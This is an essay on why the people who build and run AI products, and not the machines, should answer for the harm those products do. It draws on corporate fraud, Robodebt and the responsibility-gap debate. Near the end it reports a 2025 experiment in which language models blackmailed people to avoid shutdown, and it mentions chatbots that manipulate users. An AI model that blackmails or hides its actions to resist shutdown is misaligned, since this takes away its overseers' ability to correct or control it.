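# Holding People Accountable for the AI Products They Build

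## What it means to hold people accountable for an artefact

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people who build, own or run an AI system must answer for what it does. They must explain their conduct to someone with the standing to judge it, such as a court or a regulator, and may face consequences if the explanation fails. The practice is far older than computers. Engineers answer for bridges and car makers for brakes. People disagree about whether it can cover a product that learns and that acts without anyone directing each step.

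Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people already control corporations and governments to some degree, and can and should control AI products at least as much. They say the way to do this is to maintain "ordinary levels of human accountability" for devices.

"Ordinary" here means that the rules for the maker of a car or a building also apply to the maker of an AI product, with no exemption because the product is intelligent. It also limits what is demanded of the maker. Bryson and Theodorou do not ask for software that is deterministic or mathematically proven correct. They point out that companies can show due diligence (that they took the precautions a competent firm would take) even though their employees learn, lie, have bad days and have brains that nobody can read. Companies do this with financial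 accounts, access permissions and minutes of meetings, while regulators and police watch from outside. Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same comparison with audits. An auditor never asks a company to explain its employees' synapses, and a city can regulate cyclists without fully understanding the physics of torque.

This leads to a test of whether the person or company can show that they followed due diligence when they created the artefact, meaning the thing they built on purpose. If they cannot, Bryson and Theodorou would make them liable for what it does. The burden of proof is on the maker, who has the paperwork. The test is still more lenient than strict product liability, under which a maker pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful the maker was.

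The claim also compares AI with corporations and governments, so its strength depends on how well those institutions serve humanity. Bryson and Theodorou acknowledge a debate about how far the institutions do this rather than serve their own survival, but assume for the sake of argument that they largely do. They ask that AI make the situation no worse.

### Intelligence as a property of a thing

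Bryson and Theodorou base much of their argument on definitions. They define an agent as anything that can change the world, including chemical agents such as bleach. Computation is the systematic transformation of information from one state to another, a physical process that takes time, space and energy. Intelligence is a special case of computation that generates action from perception, so an intelligent agent can change its world in response to the opportunities and challenges it meets. AI is intelligence in an artefact, and an artefact is something that one or more humans build intentionally.

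On this account, a thermostat is intelligent because it senses the temperature and switches the heating. Bryson and Theodorou deliberately keep the category broad. They also include spellcheckers, social media platforms and driverless cars, and note that some philosophers would add corporations and governments. Nobody blames a thermostat for what it does, so if a thermostat is intelligent, intelligence cannot be what moves blame from the maker to the product.

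When people worry about intelligence, they are usually worried about moral agency or moral patiency. A moral agent is something a society holds responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is something the society expects its moral agents to protect. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Both statuses vary from place to place and can change over time. Countries disagree about the age at which a person may vote, fight in a war or marry, and many people have only recently come to see the climate as a moral patient. Intelligence describes what a thing can do, while moral agency is a status that a society gives it. A machine's intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make the machine responsible for its actions, because a society would still have to decide to hold it responsible.

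An opponent could reply that if societies confer moral agency, a society could confer it on a machine, however we define the term. Bryson accepts the premise. Responsibility, she writes, is not a fact of nature, and nothing in biology or computer science fixes a point at which human responsibility has to end. She draws her default from the word "artificial", which means that people made the thing and so are responsible for it. Anyone who wants to shift responsibility to the machine therefore has to argue for it. Showing that no such argument could succeed takes further reasons, mainly about what punishment is for and whether a machine can feel it.

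### Accountability, responsibility, liability and transparency

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, recounts a history that starts in 1085, when William I made England's property holders render a count of what they possessed. Now authorities answer to citizens instead. The word's meaning has spread so far that Bovens compares it to a dustbin full of good intentions. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People who call a firm "accountable" as praise usually mean the virtue. The mechanism is easier to check, and it is the one a court or regulator can use.

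Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. It need not have given the actor the job; a court can judge a manufacturer it did not hire. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to punish anyone. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

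Responsibility differs from accountability. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives three grounds for responsibility: someone caused the outcome, was at fault for it, or had a duty concerning it. People can be accountable without being to blame. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to argue that a person may be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact did. Conversely, someone whose moral faculties were blunted by long psychological trauma may be responsible for a crime even though full blame would be unfair. Accountability without blame matters more for AI products, because it means a court or regulator can demand an explanation from a company before anyone has found a guilty engineer.

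Kroll describes liability from the victim's side, as a debt owed to someone who has suffered harm. He uses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched in June 1996, to show that an organisation can be liable without anyone being held accountable. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, software crashed because it tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup had already crashed the same way. The guidance system interpreted the resulting bad data as a deviation from course and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers had all worked on the rocket, and many of these groups could have exposed the fault in advance, but each had looked only at its own part. The inquiry board spread responsibility across them, and no person or team answered directly for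 the failure. The agency was still plainly liable for direct losses of about $370 million. Kroll thinks that clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand more simulation and testing before the flight, which is plausible but can't be tested.

Transparency is only a means to accountability, as Kroll shows with the example of a lottery. The rule is easy to understand and the code takes minutes to write, but an operator can run the software millions of times in private and announce the draw that suits them. Publishing the code would not expose the trick, so the process itself must make cheating detectable. Bryson and Theodorou likewise argue that the goal of transparency is enough information to keep humans accountable, not complete comprehension. InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* reports that Bryson repeated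 the point in a later conference keynote, where she said that audits under European law will examine what tests a company ran and how it knew that a product was ready, not individual neurons in the network.

Lechterman also cautions that an actor can be highly accountable to one forum and not at all to another. Researchers have found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect, and an AI company could likewise be accountable to its investors but not to the public. His second caution, which is harder to meet, is that accountability can be used to check whether someone complied with a standard, but not to determine what the standard should be. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, perfectly accountable. Where people still disagree about what an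 AI system ought to do, it may be unclear what to hold people accountable for. Lechterman still thinks that forcing people to give accounts can expose gross wrongdoing in the meantime and help better standards form.

### A lift that falls

Bovens's definition identifies who answers to whom. Judging the maker of a product also requires a standard, as Lechterman insists, and trustworthy records, as Kroll insists. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a similar list from Olsen (2015), which includes establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards and being able to sanction. Accountability for a physical or digital product requires six things: a named party who answers for it, limits on the product, a standard of care, a record, a body that judges, and a consequence.

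Suppose a lift in a block of flats in the European Union drops three floors and injures a passenger. The cable, motor, controller and labour may have come from four different firms. Under *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), the installer must ensure that the lift's design, manufacture, installation and testing meet the essential safety requirements. The directive, as reproduced by EU Monitor, defines the installer as the person or company that takes responsibility for designing, making and installing the lift and placing it on the market. Without a named party, each firm could blame another, and the passenger would first have to establish whom to sue. Bryson, in her interview with InfoQ, describes the same arrangement for AI. The company that sells the product answers to the customer, as a car maker does, and then tries to recover the money from its suppliers if its contracts allow it and the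 suppliers are solvent. She rejects the idea that the duty falls on a single programmer.

A lift also has a maximum load and a maximum speed. Without these stated limits, nobody could tell whether the lift failed or the passengers overloaded it. A judge also needs a standard of care to decide how hard the installer should have tried. In the directive's first annex, the European Union calls the safety requirements "imperatives" but requires them to be read in light of the present state of the art. Without a standard of care, the judge could not assess the installer's explanation for a broken lift.

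The installer must keep the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the lift goes on the market, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Without these papers, a court has to rely on memory, and even a careful installer loses because it cannot show that it was careful. Kroll warns that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them, so a body must have the authority to read them and reach a judgement. There must also be consequences, because without them the installer can explain everything honestly and keep fitting bad cables.

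Several of these failures appeared together in Lisbon. On 3 September 2025 the Glória funicular, a 140-year-old hillside railway (and so not a lift in the directive's sense), derailed and killed 16 people. According to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, the preliminary report found that the cable was unsuitable, that nobody had tested it before installation, and that engineers at Carris, the operator, had provided no oversight. An outside company hired by Carris also did not properly supervise or maintain the line. The Portugal News (2025) reported that the log listed that day's inspections as done, but investigators found evidence that nobody had done them in the period stated. According to Trenvista, a rail news site, the national transport institute had no authority over the historic line, and the investigators could not tell which public body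 did.

Carris dismissed its head of maintenance for funiculars and trams before any court had decided who should answer for the crash. Prosecutors were still running their inquiry just before the first anniversary, according to the Ministério Público's *Descarrilamento do elevador da Glória. Ponto de situação do inquérito*. Sergio Goncalves of Reuters reported that investigators could not yet say whether the unsuitable cable had caused the crash, because other factors were also at play, so it would be wrong to conclude that the missing elements caused the deaths. An unreliable inspection log makes the cause harder to establish.

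### Design, law and political will

Bryson and Theodorou describe two means of keeping control over AI. The first is design. Engineers can limit which parts of a system its own learning may alter. For example, a car's navigation unit works out routes but has no direct control over whether the car moves. Such limits also make learning faster, because the system has fewer possibilities to search. The second is law and regulation, through which a society holds those who build, own or operate AI accountable for it. The two means depend on each other. A court can read a log (a record of what the system received and did) only if somebody chose to build logging into the product, and companies have a stronger reason to build it in when a regulator will ask for it.

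They think the technical and legal problems are fairly well understood, and that the real problem is finding the social and political will to assign accountability and keep it in place. They admit that people have already built too much AI for which nobody can account. The car industry gives their case some support, because strict regulation led manufacturers there to keep the records that other sectors neglect. In discussions in the United Kingdom, they found no real call for new legislation, and they expected ordinary enforcement of liability to be enough, given a little education and some good hiring.

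Bryson and Theodorou's confidence about design deserves more caution. Their worked examples are modular systems, such as mobile robots and navigation units, in which an engineer writes down the priorities in advance. A single large network that learns most of its behaviour from data has fewer separate parts where an engineer can impose limits. The politics may also be harder than "a little education" suggests. Digital companies operate across borders and can gain great wealth and power while evading any one nation's jurisdiction, so governments have to act together, which Bryson and Theodorou call nontrivial but already under way. The European Union has since shown some of the political will they asked for. Bryson said in a keynote covered by InfoQ that the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats digital products as products.

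## How corporations and governments are controlled, and how well it works

How much Bryson and Theodorou are asking for depends on how well people control companies and governments today. Both rely on staff who make mistakes and sometimes lie, which is why these controls exist.

### Controls on a company

A purchasing manager can steal from a company by inventing a supplier, sending the company its invoices and keeping the money. The accounts record every payment, so anyone who compares payments with deliveries can find one that bought nothing. This fails if nobody compares them, or if the manager records the payment as something hard to check, such as consultancy. Access permissions stop most employees from adding a supplier to the payment system, but not a manager whose job includes that permission. Companies close part of this gap by separating duties. One employee adds the supplier, a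 second approves the invoice and a third confirms the delivery, so the manager needs accomplices or colleagues who approve without checking. Minutes show which executives approved a decision and which papers they had. This makes it hard for a director to deny knowing about a contract, but minutes leave out whatever people agreed informally before the meeting.

Other controls come from outside management. Each year an audit firm checks a sample of the accounts, but the company it checks pays its fee, and it is better at finding errors than fraud hidden by senior managers. Directors owe the company legal duties of care and loyalty, so a director who was reckless or took company money can be sued. Those duties mainly protect the company and may not cover harm to everyone else. Susan Watson, a law professor, argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* that even a board of decent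 people cannot act on its conscience as an individual would, because directors must serve the company's interests and feel pressure to maximise its value. Regulators can demand documents without waiting for a victim, but their remit and staffing limit what they can do. Courts can force a company to hand over evidence and pay compensation, but usually after the harm and only if someone brings a case.

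The bodies with a formal duty to find fraud expose a small share of the cases that become public. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Auditors exposed 10% of the cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, exposed 7%. Employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, and regulators from outside the financial markets another 13%. They argue that employees and industry regulators expose more cases than the SEC because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while the SEC has to look for it.

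Employees who expose fraud often suffer for it. Among those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. American law gives a person who reveals a fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries. Auditors have an incentive to keep quiet, because those who expose a fraud are more likely to lose the client.

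### How much fraud nobody finds

All 216 cases had come to light, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Suspicion then fell on Andersen's other clients, which had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to search for old frauds, as did journalists and investors betting that share prices would fall. None of the companies had expected this scrutiny, so they couldn't have behaved better in advance.

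The calculation compares those companies with everyone else:

chance of detection = rate of fraud found at other companies ÷ rate of fraud found at former Andersen clients

If old frauds come to light at three in every hundred former Andersen clients, which faced extra scrutiny, but at only one in every hundred other companies, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three. This assumes that both groups had committed fraud at the same rate and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud.

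Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimate that people detect 33% of corporate fraud in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud (misleading their investors) that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing that by one-third gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud, detected or not (interval 7% to 14%). Dyck and colleagues put the yearly cost at 1.6% of the value of American listed shares, or $830 billion in 2021, using other researchers' estimates of the damage per case.

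Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than the other companies on any of the study's eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. This supports the assumption that the groups were equally dishonest, which sounds doubtful given what happened to Andersen. The study also repeated its original comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, and the difference between the groups disappeared. If the scrutiny after Enron missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than one-third.

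Other weaknesses could push the estimate the opposite way. The 33% figure draws on only 21 frauds that auditors exposed and on 168 cases in which a company corrected its published accounts. A correction need not involve fraud, and a nervous new auditor may have insisted on some corrections that another auditor would not have required. Even the securities frauds are allegations that companies settled before a verdict. The four measures that the study tried also gave different detection rates, from 29% to 52%. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft of the study, put the detection rate at one-quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. A detection rate somewhere between a quarter and a half is therefore a safer reading than a third.

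Both groups of companies operated under the same laws. Investigators had a reason to look harder at the former Andersen clients, so they found more fraud there. This suggests that existing controls could have caught many of the frauds that went undetected.

### Controls on a government

Voters can remove a government, but they vote only every few years and on every issue at once, so an election is a poor way to correct a wrong done to a small or unpopular group. In judicial review, a court decides whether an official acted lawfully, but only if someone has the money and stamina to sue. Public auditors and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against the state) can investigate a department without a lawsuit, though they depend heavily on what its staff show them. A public inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, but the government usually decides whether to hold one, and it takes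 place after the damage is done. Freedom of information laws let anyone ask for official papers. However, they commonly exempt cabinet documents and legal advice, and people cannot easily request a document they do not know exists.

Most of these controls played a part in Robodebt, an automated scheme Australia used to try to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Under its central rule, the Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or receive a debt.

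A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work, claim a benefit and truthfully report no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so the department would infer that she had concealed A$500 in every fortnight on the benefit. An expert who studied the method for the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it was especially unsuited to students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people had to find evidence of their earnings from years before.

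According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the office of the Prime Minister of Australia, reports more than 500,000 victims, but the court's lower figure is based on evidence in the case. The court also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

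### How long correction took

Lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a federal investigation of six people involved in the scheme. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The scheme started later that year.

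By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Meanwhile, a tribunal that heard welfare appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government kept using averaging because losing an individual appeal did not force it to change the rule for everyone who had not appealed.

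In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone that November, more than four years after it started. In the same month, victims began a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. The government admitted in that case that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records. In 2020 it reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

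That commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, was set up only after the opposition promised it and won the 2022 election. It obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its evidence led to a new claim that officials had knowingly abused their powers. In June 2026 the court set aside the original settlement of about A$112 million and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement comes to A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

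Taxpayers bear that cost. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, complained that no minister had been sacked, demoted or sanctioned. The government lost office a year later, but the result cannot show how many voters had Robodebt in mind. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who as minister had authorised work on the proposal in 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

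Making a system easy to understand does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. Robodebt's central calculation was just a division by 26, and officials and lawyers understood what was wrong with it, but the scheme continued.

### Why a company might count as a kind of AI

Companies and governments are useful comparisons for AI only if they resemble it in the ways that matter for control. Part of the case that they do comes from *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, meaning that it has beliefs and aims and acts on them. Groups clearly act, but it is harder to show that a group's beliefs can differ from those of its members.

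Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a product. They agree to release it only if it has passed its safety tests and customers will use it as intended.

| Director | Has it passed the tests? | Will customers use it as intended? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. For each condition, a majority thinks the product meets it, yet a majority opposes releasing the product. The board can't follow the majority on all three questions and still give coherent reasons for what it does. If it votes only on the two conditions and accepts what follows, it will release a product that two of its three members would have held back. Its position then depends on its procedure as well as on what its members think. List and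 Pettit conclude that statements about what an organisation believes or intends can be literally true.

Bryson and Theodorou write that some would call companies and governments "excellent examples of AI" under their broad definition, because people build these institutions on purpose. They acknowledge that these artefacts have humans inside them. Their main inference doesn't depend on the label. They argue that companies can be governed even though nobody can read their employees' minds, so an unreadable neural network doesn't by itself make an AI system ungovernable.

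People can control companies without completely understanding them, so control doesn't require complete understanding. But the controls that work on companies may not work on AI, because employees and software differ in more than how hard they are to understand.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When punishing a company works, it does so because people inside it have something to lose. Pettit argues that holding a whole company responsible gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on the board and managers. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that nothing similar can happen inside an AI system, because it isn't made up of people. They imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The software would continue to discriminate, whereas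 if every member of a racist organisation had the same change of heart, they would start removing its racist policies.

Like Bryson and Theodorou, they argue against the idea that an AI system could be morally responsible in the way a company supposedly is. But the difference they identify also weakens several of the controls on companies. Separation of duties works partly because the second employee may refuse to risk a job or a prison sentence for the first. A program has no job or freedom to lose, and two copies of it may well make the same mistake, so using one to approve the other's work adds less than a second person would. A company that replaces its clerks with software also loses people who might notice a fraud and report it, and employees exposed more of the frauds in the 2009 study than auditors did.

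Software also lets a mistake harm more people, and faster. A clerk who misreads a rule harms the people whose files they handle. The Australian government put its misreading into an automated process and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people while the tribunal was still hearing appeals one at a time. A program that makes thousands of decisions an hour can do a great deal of damage before the next monthly board meeting or yearly audit.

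In some respects software is easier to control than staff. A company can record every input and output, which it could not decently do to its employees, and investigators can often rerun a saved copy on the disputed cases. The company can also withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once. These advantages depend on someone keeping the records and the saved copy, and being willing to use them.

In *Regulation*, a set of lecture slides, Bryson answers the objection about fear by arguing that regulating AI itself is impossible but regulating the people who develop and use it is essential. The focus is on how they build, train, test, deploy and monitor the system. Those people do fear losing money, jobs and liberty. Bhargava and Velasquez claim that once an AI agent is acting autonomously, no human takes part in the act and so there is nobody to deter. That seems wrong for their own example of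 mortgage software. A lender keeps the software running, and the lender's managers can test its decisions and switch it off.

Bryson's reply restores deterrence if decision-makers cannot hide behind a shell company or blame the machine. It does less about speed, because even a manager who fears a fine can't review ten thousand decisions in a morning. For fast systems, most of the control has to come from testing and built-in limits before release, or from automatic checks while the system runs.

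### What comparable control would promise

If people controlled AI products about as well as they control large companies and democratic governments, someone harmed by a product could expect that an organisation would have to answer for it, that a court could obtain the records, and that they would have a reasonable chance of compensation. Robodebt's victims got most of these things, although some waited more than a decade and money could not undo the worst of the harm. This would be an improvement for many AI products, given Bryson and Theodorou's complaint that there are already too many systems that nobody can account for.

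Comparable control would not ensure that people caught most wrongdoing. The one-third estimate doesn't carry over to AI, because it concerns misleading statements to investors rather than dangerous products, but it comes from one of the most heavily audited parts of the economy. Comparable control also would not ensure that an organisation quickly stopped a harmful practice after its own lawyers had warned against it, or that the individuals responsible were penalised. Bryson and Theodorou ask for "similar or greater" control. A product that thousands of organisations run at the same time would need greater control, because a correction that takes four years would be too slow.

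## Why people should answer for AI products, and not the machine

When controls on a company or a government work, it is because some person stands to lose money, a job or their freedom. Bryson and Theodorou base much of their case for human accountability on this. They argue that a penalty aimed at a machine changes nothing because it threatens nobody. When a reader asked how the law could make "synthetic persons" answer for their acts, Bryson (2018) replied in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* that it can't, and made the same argument at greater length.

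### The argument from dissuasion

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Law keeps order mainly by dissuasion. People learn in advance what a wrong will cost them, and most of them avoid it.
2. A cost dissuades only a party that minds paying it. People mind losing money, company, standing and years of a short life.
3. Nobody can safely build an AI product that minds these losses as people do.
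4. A penalty on the product therefore dissuades nobody.
5. If the law still lets the product answer for a harm, the people who built it or put it to work avoid the cost, and others will copy them.

The person who answers for a system must be the person who controls it, so Bryson concludes that whoever chooses to let it run autonomously must be the one who goes to jail or pays the fine.

Bryson and Theodorou support the claim about dissuasion with an example. If someone kills your partner and goes to prison, you get back nothing comparable to what you lost, but you feel you have won something. They think people have lived with courts and penalties for so long that they mistake justice for compensation. Prison works as a penalty because people, like other social animals, dread isolation. Bryson adds that even a guppy dies of stress when cut off from its group.

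Shell companies provide the evidence that people would hide behind a machine. A shell company has few assets and separates the people who decide what it does from the people who would suffer if it did wrong. Bryson describes builders who start a project only so that it can go bankrupt and launder money. The janitors may suffer when the company fails, but the people who planned the failure do not. Bryson and Theodorou conclude that legal personhood for companies is acceptable only as far as the law still dissuades the real people in charge. They see a milder version of the problem in weapons and chains of command, which also distance people from the consequences of their decisions and so make terrible decisions easier to take.

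### How well the premises hold up

Whether penalties change behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the penalty and the offence. Philosophers dispute whether deterrence is the main purpose of law. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, lists four common reasons for punishment: retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation, and preventing the offender from doing it again. A society might want to condemn a wrong even if the penalty deterred nobody, and Chesterman accepts that fining an "electronic person" might be better than leaving a crime unpunished.

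Compensation is a larger problem for the argument. Bryson cites the American case in which a jury awarded a large sum to a woman badly burned by McDonald's coffee, and says that a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler. But most of that award was punitive damages, which American courts add to punish the defendant. In an ordinary injury claim, the defendant pays roughly what the victim lost. Bryson and Theodorou admit that one could imagine a machine paying compensation, and a machine with a bank account or an insurance policy could do so without suffering. Their argument therefore shows that taking the money from the machine would give nobody a reason to build the next one better, but not that a machine could never compensate victims.

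Chesterman argues that a fine would shape an AI system's behaviour only if the system were programmed to maximise economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. Such a system might not need to suffer to be deterred. A chess program gives up a pawn to save its queen and feels nothing, and an AI agent (software that pursues a task over many steps) with a budget and a goal might avoid fines in the same way. But someone has to design the system to weigh the fine, and a designer who can do that could try to make it obey the law in the first place.

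Bryson argues that a machine cannot mind a penalty because engineers build well-designed systems out of separate modules. She imagines a robot with a timer that sets off a bomb once the robot has been alone for five minutes. Solitude would be far more destructive to the robot than ten minutes of loneliness is to a person, but it wouldn't motivate the robot to do anything. If someone put the same device in a phone, she suggests, no part of the phone would care, including the address book and the alarm clock.

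This is persuasive about phones but less so about a large neural network, in which training can spread a tendency through everything the system does. Bryson wrote in 2018 that existing AI does not mind when people switch it off. Martin Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which leading language models often resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. This shows that a system can act as though it had something to lose, though it isn't evidence of pain. Relying on threats against such a system would still be rash, because it might respond by hiding what it had done.

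The claim that nobody can *safely* build a machine that suffers combines a prediction with a moral judgement. Bryson and Theodorou predict that engineers probably cannot build such a machine and certainly could not guarantee that it was safe. Future research could show that it can be built, but Bryson's moral objection would remain. She asks what right anyone would have to make and sell something that can suffer. The prediction that companies would use machines to shield themselves from responsibility is the best-supported premise, because people already use companies that way.

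### Correcting a machine instead of punishing it

Andy Masley rejects this framing in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a response to a popular image, apparently from an old IBM presentation, with the line that a computer can never be held accountable. He agrees that nobody can socially punish a computer, but considers punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour. An employer can't perform neurosurgery on an employee who keeps making mistakes, or film them day and night. A company can do the equivalent to software, and can replace every copy of a bad version at once.

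Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Everyone could see whose car it was, and the company had recordings and a strong reason to improve the software. Human drivers often speed away before anyone reads the number plate. Masley's rough guess is that they hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, but his point about monitoring doesn't depend on that figure.

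Masley is right that software is easier to inspect and change than a person, but a company has to inspect and change it, and the company needs a reason to act on a complaint. In his example, Waymo has a reason because even minor bad publicity would cost it a lot of money. The example works because people can hold the company to account. A company has less reason to remove a fault that makes money, such as a chatbot's tendency to keep lonely users talking for hours, and the users may never learn that it is a fault. The Australian government could have corrected Robodebt's averaging rule with little technical effort, but it took more than four years to stop using it.

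A correction also doesn't always last. Hilbert reports scores for emotional grooming and manipulation from KORA, a test of how safely chatbots treat children. In order of release, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. The jump to 90% supports Masley, because no one could retrain millions of people so thoroughly. The later fall means that someone outside the company still has to check each new version. Retraining the model also doesn't help a family that an earlier version harmed, or explain why the company released that version.

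### Values that evolved with people

Bryson and Theodorou also argue for keeping people in charge because human ethics, desires and even tastes evolved with human societies and helped maintain them. They see no coherent sense in which machines could enjoy pleasures on humanity's behalf. Their argument is aimed mainly at people who hope that intelligent machines will one day replace humanity as its descendants. Some of these people expect machines to be immortal, which Bryson and Theodorou attribute to treating computation as pure mathematics. But computation is a physical process that needs time, space and energy, and the average working life of a machine is far shorter than that of a human or even a chimpanzee.

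The fact that human values evolved doesn't show that only human interests should count, because where a value came from doesn't settle what it applies to. People evolved to care about their own group, for example, but have come to care about whales too. Bryson and Theodorou don't deny that other creatures matter. They say they will consider the experiences of machines once humanity has agreed to stop making rats and cows suffer. Their point about evolution is a reason not to hand control of society to machines, but it does little to settle who should be held liable when a delivery robot knocks someone over. The argument from dissuasion answers that question better.

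### The responsibility gap

Even if a machine cannot usefully answer for a harm, it might still be unfair to make a person do so. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, summarises the problem as one of systems that become very difficult or even impossible for people to predict and control as they learn from their surroundings. People normally hold someone responsible only for what they could know about and control. If nobody could foresee what the system would do, it seems unfair to blame anyone.

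Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes get it wrong. The weapon selected the target, but nobody can punish a weapon. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war. His argument is awkward for Bryson, who infers that a person must answer because a machine cannot be punished. Sparrow starts from the same premise and infers that perhaps nobody can answer.

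Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people have several ways of holding each other responsible and can adapt them to new technology. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three philosophical meanings of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. An engineer who could not have predicted a particular failure may be hard to regard as its author, but she can still have had a duty to test for failures of that kind, and she can still explain what she tested and why. Much of the supposed gap disappears if responsibility can mean more than blame for a particular outcome.

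John Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and thinks people should welcome some of them. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will carry the choice for life, whichever patient she saves. Letting a machine choose might spare her that burden. This is a humane argument about guilt, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from explaining itself. The family of the patient who died can still ask who wrote the machine's rule, whether anyone checked it for bias and why the hospital had only one ventilator.

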